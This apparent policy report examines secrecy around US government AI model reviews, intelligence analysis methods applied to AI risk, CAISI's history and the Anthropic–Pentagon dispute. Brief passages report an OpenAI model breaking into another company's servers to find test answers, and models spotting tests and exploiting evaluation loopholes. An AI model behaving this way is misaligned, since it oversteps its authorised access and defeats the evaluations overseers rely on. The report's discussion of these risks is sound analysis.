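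Testing AI is a young science, and a result can depend on how skilfully the tester prompts the model or whether the model cheats. An OpenAI model has broken into another company's servers to look for the answers to a test. If a model cheated on a classified test, far fewer people would be able to notice. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help outside researchers and because the center had used them to warn businesses off insecure Chinese models. Budd also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two agencies to work together.

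Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, raised a more practical objection in a comment quoted in the LessWrong post. Most employees of AI companies have no clearance, so if the threshold is secret, researchers cannot know whether the government would cover the model they are training. The order partly addresses this by letting a company ask. But Neil Chilson, another critic quoted in the post, pointed out that the government has no firm deadline for replying, so a company could finish a model before finding out. Ball also suspected that officials were using secrecy to hide their failure to agree on anything better than measuring the computation used to train a model. This was a guess, though the vague definitions in the leaked framework make it more plausible.

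Companies also have no way to challenge the threshold, because they cannot read it. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that the NSA applies the label "covered" through a test "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). Companies can choose only whether to hand over a model after it is labeled. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Cooley, contrasts the NSA's test with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI systems by risk are public.

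Trump's adviser David Sacks said the order was meant only for models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and would not affect routine updates. Outsiders could not check this, because the order's text does not include that limit and the text that might settle the matter is secret.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a hypothetical abuse in which an administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner with early access to the best models before an election, and leaves out the Democrats. The Center leans Democratic, and there is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and in July it cleared the model for a broad launch, weeks before the framework was finished.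 The Center wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government restricts a model.

Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that smaller companies outside the August briefing might not volunteer for reviews because they knew too little about them. Secrecy meant to protect the program could therefore reduce participation in it.

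Most foreign experts cannot get an American clearance. The 30-day review also comes before release to "other trusted partners", which could shut out Britain's AI Security Institute and METR, an American nonprofit that tests models, according to the LessWrong post. Axios found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify. Excluding the British institute would be a loss, since it helped CAISI test Kimi K3 and has far more money and staff. Hammond also warned that having a spy agency review models before release could make Europeans less willing to trust them.

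The NSA also has an interest in the outcome. Trump's June memorandum calls for getting the most advanced models to national security staff "without delay". The New York Times, as cited by Defense One, reported that the NSA was already trying out Mythos to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The models that do best on a test of hacking skill are the most dangerous, and also the most useful to an agency that hacks. This doesn't mean the NSA will judge dishonestly, but it makes outside checks more valuable.

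### Dissent behind closed doors

Cleared employees who think a model is unsafe cannot share classified results with journalists or with colleagues who lack a clearance. They can go to an agency's inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but neither can tell the public much. The government can also revoke the clearances these employees need to do their jobs, and courts rarely review those decisions.

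The history of the atomic bomb gives reasons to worry that classification and clearances can be used against dissent. After the war, Leo Szilard wanted to publish his petition against using the bomb on Japan without warning, but Army security officers classified it as secret. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance, and the charges against him included opposing a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department voided that decision in 2022, long after his death.

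Clearances can also change whom people listen to. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled warning Henry Kissinger in 1968 that people who gain access to secret intelligence soon stop learning from anyone without it. This is especially likely in AI risk work, because most of the people who understand the models best work in companies and universities and have never held a clearance. An official who has seen the NSA's test results may discount a researcher who has not, even when the researcher has spotted a flaw in the test.

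### Who wanted the secrecy?

The law accounts for the nuclear testing, the exclusion of foreigners and the lifelong review of former officials' writing. These rules would apply even if the AI risk field had never hired national security veterans, but they matter more to the field because it has.

Companies wanted some secrecy too. Trump's order provides for protection of their intellectual property and nondisclosure terms for anyone in government who handles their models. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize the company, though no security agency required this. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. But companies don't always prefer secrecy. OpenAI called for the government to strengthen CAISI the week before officials silenced it.

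The framework is not classified, so withholding it was the administration's choice. The officials most closely linked with the 2026 system were not people the AI risk field had hired. The Wall Street Journal described the June order as a win for Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, a former investor, and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, who came from Republican Party work and was among those who told CAISI to stop publishing. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees control over AI policy shifting from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies, and attributes this largely to "innocuous lab decisions and mad executive scrambles".

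The recruits' clearest contribution was to the earlier Biden memorandum, which came from a White House where former CSET staff worked on technology policy. It gave the NSA the job of testing models' hacking abilities but kept a civilian institute in charge of unclassified testing. Trump's June memorandum replaced the Biden memorandum. RAND, under Jason Matheny, recommended protecting the most valuable model weights as strictly as top secret intelligence, but that proposal covers only the weights and would not stop anyone from publishing test results.

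The presence of national security veterans in AI work is probably more a result of secrecy than a cause of it. A company that may learn the result of its own test only "as appropriate" has good reason to employ people whom officials are allowed to tell. Those employees then know things about the company's models that they cannot share with its other safety researchers, even to explain why a release has to wait.

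## Does intelligence tradecraft improve AI risk assessment?

Much of what national security veterans know is secret, but their methods for weighing evidence, which intelligence agencies call analytic tradecraft, are mostly public. People who defend hiring these veterans can fairly count the methods among the skills that the AI risk field lacked. Psychologists have tested several of these methods, with mixed results. Analysts who put numbers on their forecasts have done well, but the best-known technique for comparing explanations has not been shown to improve accuracy.

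### Words, odds and confidence

In 1951 American intelligence officers wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA office that drafted the estimate, asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%, he writes in *Words of Estimative Probability*.

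ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets a common rule for expressing likelihood in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. Analysts who state a likelihood must choose from a fixed set of terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick.

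| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
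| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The US and UK intelligence scales for expressing probability differ slightly. US analysts would call an event with a 42% chance "unlikely", while UK analysts would call it a "realistic possibility", which sounds much more worrying.

Both systems separate likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, which describes how solid the basis for that estimate is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The analyst might also give a 50% chance that a foreign laboratory will finish a new model this year, but with low confidence because the estimate rests on one engineer's remarks. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, the rigor of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is.

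An analyst's likelihood estimate and confidence level can contradict each other. In a training paper, the National Intelligence University calls it nonsensical to write that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow and then express low confidence in that judgment. Low confidence implies thin evidence, which cannot support near certainty. ICD 203 also forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

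Other parts of ICD 203 would be useful to anyone who writes about AI risk. Analysts must distinguish what their sources report from what they assume, explain what would follow if an important assumption proved wrong, and say when a judgment has changed since their last report. They may not shape a judgment to support a policy. This rule would be hard to apply in the AI risk field, where the same organizations often estimate a danger and campaign for measures against it.

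One practitioner, writing in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, calls the scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and describes sitting through debates over whether an event was likely or very likely. The writer says analysts seldom use it, partly because much of their best work happens in quick emails and phone calls. The complaint is reasonable for such informal exchanges, but a published estimate of AI risk may influence policy for years, so spending an afternoon on its wording seems worthwhile.

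### Four techniques

In a *key assumptions check*, analysts list what must be true for their conclusion to hold and ask how they know each point is true. For example, someone who concludes that export controls will keep a country two years behind in AI is probably assuming that smugglers cannot supply enough chips to close the gap.

*Indicators and warning* means deciding in advance which observable events would suggest that a danger is approaching, and then watching for them. A good indicator is hard to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Allies must be working on a bomb.

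A *red team* stages mock attacks, as in cybersecurity, or argues against an agency's settled view.

*Analysis of competing hypotheses* is the most elaborate of the four. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Analysts list every plausible explanation and all the relevant evidence, then make a table showing whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. They set aside evidence that fits every explanation equally well, since it can't help them choose. They then favor the explanation with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it. Finally, they test how much the result depends on a few pieces of evidence and list future events that would change it.

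### Where AI risk work uses them

The clearest use of the probability yardstick is in official assessments of cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, applied it throughout *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. The NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would make parts of hacking more effective, and highly likely that the gains would come from improving existing methods, with few new ones. It thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027.

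Eighteen months later, readers can begin to check these judgments. Alexander Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) that the NCSC had observed a sharp increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. That fits the first two judgments well. The third is harder to score because the NCSC had not defined "fully automated" or "advanced". Attackers were using AI agents built on ready-made hacking software, but reasonable people could disagree about whether a fully automated, advanced attack had happened. The probability scale defines "unlikely" but not the other terms in the judgment. The 2025 assessment also gives no confidence ratings, although the British guidance had come out two months earlier.

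A later NCSC judgment should be easier to check. In November 2026, the agency said criminals were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) works differently because it can measure what models do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends. AISI published the old estimates beside the new evidence and wrote that it was unclear whether a faster trend had begun. Under ICD 203, analysts are supposed to explain changes this way, though any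 careful scientist would do the same.

Think tanks have borrowed some of these habits. For example, CSET's estimate of Chinese AI spending includes a confidence statement, and the Belfer Center's pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism contains falsifiable predictions.

International scientific reports have been less strict. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the summary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it is "plausible" that AI progress could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. Because the same word applies to all three outcomes, a minister could not tell from it which to prepare for first. Elsewhere the report does draw on scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose methods grew out of a US intelligence program.

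RAND's main contribution is the Delphi method, which its researchers developed in the 1950s, before the AI risk field existed. Experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their estimates. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes using the method to judge AI companies' arguments that their models are safe, with language models in place of the experts. Anyone could then rerun the process and get a similar answer. But the models may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data, and rerunning the process would then give the same wrong answer.

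### A worked example: is a rival hiding an AGI program?

Suppose analysts have to judge whether a rival state is secretly running a large program to build AGI. The evidence and numbers in this example are invented; the public record on China appears earlier in this report. Before looking at any evidence, the analysts estimate a 20% chance, perhaps because a few governments with similar means and motives have hidden large weapons programs. They then collect three pieces of evidence.

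| Evidence | Hidden program | No hidden program | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records show no unexplained giant data center | Inconsistent | Consistent | 0.3 |
| The country's leading AI researchers still publish openly | Inconsistent | Consistent | 0.7 |
| The government denies having such a program | Consistent | Consistent | 1.0 |

The middle columns are the matrix that Heuer's technique requires. Two items count against the hidden program and none against the alternative, so the technique favors the alternative. The denial doesn't help decide between them, since a government would deny having a secret program whether or not it had one.

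The last column adds something the matrix lacks. A likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence would be if the program existed with how probable it would be if it did not. A ratio of 0.3 means that the analysts think they would be less than a third as likely to find no giant data center if there were a program. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplies the starting odds by each ratio. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25:

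0.25 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.0525

Odds of 0.0525 are a probability of about 5%, at the boundary between "almost no chance" and "very unlikely" on the American scale.

The matrix alone cannot produce that figure, because it leaves out the analyst's initial estimate. Analysts who began at 50% would end at about 17%, and those who began at 1% at about 0.2%, yet both groups would fill in the same matrix, with two marks against the program. The basic matrix also gives the missing data center and the open publications equal weight, though the first is much stronger evidence.

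Multiplying the ratios assumes that the items of evidence are independent. If a country that had built no data center would let its researchers publish anyway, the second item adds nothing to the first and the answer is about 7%.

Deception makes a bigger difference. If the rival is good at concealment, it may have split the program among ordinary commercial sites and ordered its researchers to keep publishing. The analysts might then raise the first two ratios to 0.9 and 0.95, and the probability would stay near its starting point, at about 18%. The result therefore depends on the assumption that such a program would be visible, which the matrix does not include. A key assumptions check should identify it.

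In this example, a halt in publishing could also serve as an indicator. Suppose most of the country's leading researchers stopped publishing within a few months, as the fission physicists did, and the analysts thought this six times as likely with a program as without one. Replacing the likelihood ratio of 0.7 with 6 gives odds of 0.45, or a probability of about 31%. Setting the ratio beforehand makes it harder to dismiss the halt or overreact to it.

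### Does comparing hypotheses help?

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested Heuer's technique on 50 young analysts at a British intelligence organization, who had an average of 14 months' experience. The researchers trained a randomly chosen half of them in the technique for half a day before the test. All 50 then had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 items of evidence such as the language he spoke. The researchers supplied each tribe's share of the population and how common each trait was, so the problem had a right answer. By Bayes' rule, the man had a 46% chance of belonging to the Conda tribe and a 31% chance of belonging to the more numerous Dengo.

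| Result | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the size of each tribe | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 who could be checked |

Guessing at random would have been right a quarter of the time, and neither group did much better. Trained analysts were more thorough, but most ignored the tribes' sizes, which correspond to the 20% in the worked example. The technique gives no instructions for using such figures. Only five of the 25 followed its central rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe.

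A trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. A defender of the technique might also object that Heuer designed it for unclear evidence and dishonest sources, whereas the trial's imaginary prisoner had taken a truth serum. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. That is plausible but untested, and listing alternatives may help most when nobody has supplied the list.

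*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analyzed the probabilities that the same analysts gave. The untrained group was slightly more accurate than the trained group. But adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, reduced the typical error by 61%. An AI risk organization could do the same with a spreadsheet, without any intelligence veterans.

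Two newer studies raise doubts about the problem the technique is supposed to solve. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found that Heuer's table layout did not reduce confirmation bias among 161 people, but putting the hypotheses in rows instead of columns did. In the second study, most of the 62 military analysts showed no such bias to begin with.

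An AI risk team should not expect the matrix to improve its answers. Writing down alternatives may still help colleagues see where they disagree, which these trials did not measure.

### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

The best evidence in favor of intelligence analysts comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) covers 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. Internal drafts gave each forecast a probability out of ten, which the analysts' managers reviewed and removed before officials saw the report. Two outside experts judged whether the forecast events had happened.

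The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and one who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The Canadians scored 0.074. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

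The analysts were also too cautious, especially on difficult and important questions. Events that they called 75% likely happened more than 75% of the time. Mandel and Barnes show that a mechanical correction, such as changing 75% to 90%, would have removed most of the error. Underconfidence is better than overconfidence, but it could matter for AI risk, where an underconfident warning might not persuade anyone.

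The figures leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, which were worded too loosely to tell whether they had come true. When Mandel and Barnes included these as partial or unknown outcomes, the score worsened only to 0.090. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 of them by translating words such as "likely" into numbers. It found the same accuracy and underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics explained the accuracy.

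Neither study had a comparison group, so neither can show that tradecraft caused the success. The Canadian forecasters also had postgraduate degrees, knowledge of their regions and managers who questioned their numbers, which could explain their success. All their forecasts concerned the next year or so.

The Good Judgment Project did compare methods. IARPA, which Jason Matheny later directed, paid for a forecasting tournament from 2011, and Tetlock and colleagues entered a large team of volunteers. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 world events over two years. The people who were consistently better than others tended to be more intelligent, better informed about politics and more open-minded. People also did better if they had training in probability or worked in teams that shared information and argued over reasons.

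This is the most useful thing the intelligence world has given the AI risk field, but it owes little to intelligence officers' experience, since psychologists designed the project and amateurs made the forecasts. Its lesson is to write down probabilities on questions with clear answers, score them, and combine the judgments of people who have scored well.

Researchers still dispute whether such methods beat ordinary intelligence reports. One study found that forecasts from an internal prediction market, where American intelligence staff traded on future events, were more accurate than the probabilities readers inferred from intelligence reports. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, a reply to that study, points out that the readers' own forecasts were as accurate as the market's, and slightly more accurate after they had read the reports. So the reports may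 have been informative but badly worded, which would be an argument for Kent's scale.

### Events without precedents

Accuracy in forecasting next year's elections and wars is weak evidence of accuracy about a catastrophe that has never happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, asked 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, about threats to human survival. The median specialist in AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at less than 0.4%. The groups' estimates barely converged after months of discussion, even though participants could earn money for good arguments, and nobody can score the forecasts in time for the results to be useful.

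The same tournament's nearer-term questions are more worrying for people who trust track records. One was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters gave roughly a 2% chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists about 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. One question cannot show who is right about extinction, but it suggests that skill at forecasting politics, where the safest prediction is often that little will change, may not carry over to a technology that improves this fast.

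No one has a track record of predicting AI catastrophe. The best available substitute is a record of predicting smaller developments that could lead to one, which intelligence analysts would call indicators. The AI Security Institute's doubling times are an example, since anyone who thinks loss of control is close should be able to predict what the next model will do. It is hard to agree on which unexpected results should change anyone's mind about the risk of catastrophe, and tradecraft offers no formula for that.

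Tradecraft also assumes an adversary with secrets. This suits the NCSC, which focuses on hackers, better than researchers who worry about accidents. A flaw in a model's training involves no hidden plan, and engineers with access to the model are best placed to find it.

Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed. Intelligence officers have long had to consider whether a source knows that someone is watching. ICD 203 requires analysts to consider "possible denial and deception" when they describe a source, and a similar note would suit a report on a model's test results. No study has yet tested whether people with intelligence training are better at catching a model that behaves well only when tested.

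### Team B and Iraq

Tradecraft can also make a threat look larger than it is. In 1976, after hawkish critics complained that the CIA was too relaxed about Soviet nuclear forces, its director, George H. W. Bush, let outside experts examine the same classified material as its analysts and write competing estimates. The best-known group, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, came to be called Team B. It was a red team with full access, as textbooks recommend.

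Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviets to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. Its members also looked for evidence of a Soviet system that could detect American submarines without using sound, found none, and suggested that the Soviets might have already deployed one in secret.

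Team B treated a lack of evidence for a Soviet weapon as a sign of good concealment, which is like giving the missing data center in the worked example a ratio of 1 or more. By that reasoning, failing to find a weapon could never have reassured them. Bush's advisers had chosen the panel for its skeptical view of Moscow, so the exercise tested the CIA's assumptions but not Team B's. Some suspicion was justified, though, because the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program.

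The Iraq case shows that careful-sounding language offers little protection against error. In an October 2002 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that analysts had presumed the weapons existed, read ambiguous evidence as confirming it, and not used red teams or similar checks to challenge the presumption. Iraq had hidden weapons before, so analysts took the lack of evidence as a sign that it was still hiding them. The estimate included a dissent on the nuclear program from the State Department's intelligence bureau, but this did not change the main judgment.

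Congress ordered reforms the same year, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007. Its rules on assumptions and alternatives are largely a response to Iraq. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the failure for the CIA, thought that better methods would have made the analysts less certain without reversing their conclusion, because the belief that Iraq had weapons was reasonable given what they knew. Lower confidence, say 60% instead of 95%, could still matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to go to war.

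Estimates of a rival's AGI program are prone to the same mistake. The evidence is thin, the rival has reasons to hide it, and the people who ask for the estimate may already favor a crash program of their own. An analyst who thinks the rival has an AGI program should be able to name, in advance, a finding that would lower the estimate.

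## How much influence and access did the recruits gain, and did it last?

Defenders of the hiring promised above all that it would bring influence in government. By that measure, the recruits did best between October 2022, when President Biden restricted chip sales to China, and October 2024, when he signed a memorandum on AI and national security. Former CSET staff held senior White House posts in those years, and RAND advised them. President Trump has since repealed or replaced most of the resulting policy. The chip controls remain in a looser form, and a small office that tests AI models also remains.

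| Episode | What the AI risk field wanted | Who acted | What remained in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Reports to government from developers of the largest models | Biden, with help from RAND | No federal reporting duty |
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | A public body able to test advanced models | Commerce Department | The office, under its third name |
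| Security memorandum, October 2024 | Routine testing, shared between civilian and secret agencies | Biden's White House | The division of labor, with the NSA now dominant |
| Pentagon dispute, from January 2026 | Room for companies to refuse some military uses | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, against Anthropic | Anthropic's limits, and its exclusion from Pentagon work |
| Withdrawal of two models, June 2026 | A lawful way to stop an unsafe release | Commerce Department | The models back on sale, and no new law |

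### Biden's order and memorandum

Congress had passed no law on advanced AI, so Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. A company had to tell the Commerce Department if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations (100 trillion trillion). For models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The company also had to report how it protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests.

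That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order and had pushed for the reporting requirement. This fits Jason Matheny's remark to RAND staff about informing "a key executive action". It is the clearest case of the AI risk field getting a domestic safety rule through a recruit. The security argument was also useful in practice, because the White House had no obvious power to demand such reports without a defense statute.

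Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule the previous September that would have required quarterly reports from companies, but had not finalized it. The reports companies filed under the order were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of them changed an official's mind.

The October 2024 memorandum had a more lasting effect, although Trump replaced it in June 2026. In it, Biden made the AI Safety Institute the companies' main government contact for voluntary testing and listed the dangers it should test for, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", a model's ability to act on its own. The office's present mission, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, keeps its role as main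 contact almost unchanged. The office also still leads unclassified tests, as Biden had arranged. Its listed examples of risk are now cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and no longer include autonomy.

The parts of the memorandum familiar to any security official outlasted the part closest to what the AI risk field fears. The office's staff have continued to work on that subject, though. NIST's listed publications include a guide to preparing for incidents while companies train and test models, and the office's blog has covered models that cheat on evaluations.

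### One office, three names

The US institute began with a small budget. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial wiki page, puts it at $10 million and counts more than 280 organizations in the consortium that advised the institute. The first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from economic policy, not security. She left in February 2025, when people who followed the institute feared that Trump's cuts to the federal workforce would gut it. Fortune (2025) reported that when she left, she wrote that no other group in government could match the institute's technical skill. Few people disputed this, though a departing director could be expected to think so.

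In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By March 2026, according to NIST (2026), its five focus areas were spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries. Some of the institute's earlier work could continue under secure deployment, but none of the five areas was about AI escaping human control.

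The third name followed from an order in September 2026 that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some agencies were still using the old term in December. Seth Baum used to avoid mentioning superintelligence in meetings with security officials because they would not take it seriously. Those officials now have to use the word, but Trump adopted it mainly to praise the technology. He also said that it "might be too super" at times and that people had to be "a little bit careful with that".

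The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration's first choice in 2026 was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, according to the Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026). The job went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, Axios reported. NIST's director then ran the center as well.

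Meanwhile, control of the center was moving to the White House. Lutnick had invited two presidential advisers, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to manage it with him. In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to work under the two advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move may be sensible, but it would take three senior people out of an office that had already lost its director.

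Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once. The evidence of decline is mixed. Since Biden left office, CAISI has gained access to more companies through new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also renegotiated its earlier agreements to suit Lutnick's priorities. In late 2026 it was inviting comments on how to measure "uplift", the extent to which a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. The office can still do technical work, but it no longer publishes its assessments of American models and has little say over how officials use them. There are no public figures on how many of its Biden-era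 specialists remain, so the loss of expertise is hard to measure.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic is a good test of whether insiders can restrain a government, because it had so many. In August 2025 it announced a council of former senior officials that included an acting defense secretary from Trump's first term. Six months later the Pentagon was threatening to cut ties with the company.

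Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses a court opinion to reconstruct the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the wording. Amodei refused on 26 February.

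Trump then ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label meant for products that could let someone sabotage or spy on government systems. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff and contractors up to 180 days to remove Claude. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) noted that officials normally use this authority against foreign adversaries, and that the decision endangered a $200 million contract.

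Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the main justification, cited the company's refusal and its power to change Claude's safeguards and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the contractor was Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael wrote that the executive's question made him worry that the company might make its software stop working.

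This episode fits poorly with the theory that access brings influence. Anthropic could ask about the raid only because the military was already using its model. The question did not change the operation, as far as outsiders know, and it became a reason to remove the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In the spring, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's ban, but an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon's exclusion stand. As a result, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, Anthropic could keep working with civilian agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon.

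Justice Department lawyers argued before Judge Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it inspects hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). AI safety researchers have made the same point for years as a reason for caution about military use, but the government used it against Anthropic, which wanted that caution.

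Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after labeling it a danger. Michael answered that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*, and he was right because the second designation rested on a different law.

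The Washington court upheld that one by two votes to one on 25 September. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority reasoned that this requires no bad motive, since the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no hidden switch for turning Claude off. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever.

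If the majority's reading stands, its definition seems broad enough to cover any developer that, against a customer's wishes, trains a model to refuse certain requests. Such training is the most common way to make a model safer. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was about deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would know it risked the same label if it refused Hegseth's demands.

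On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The label stays in place for now.

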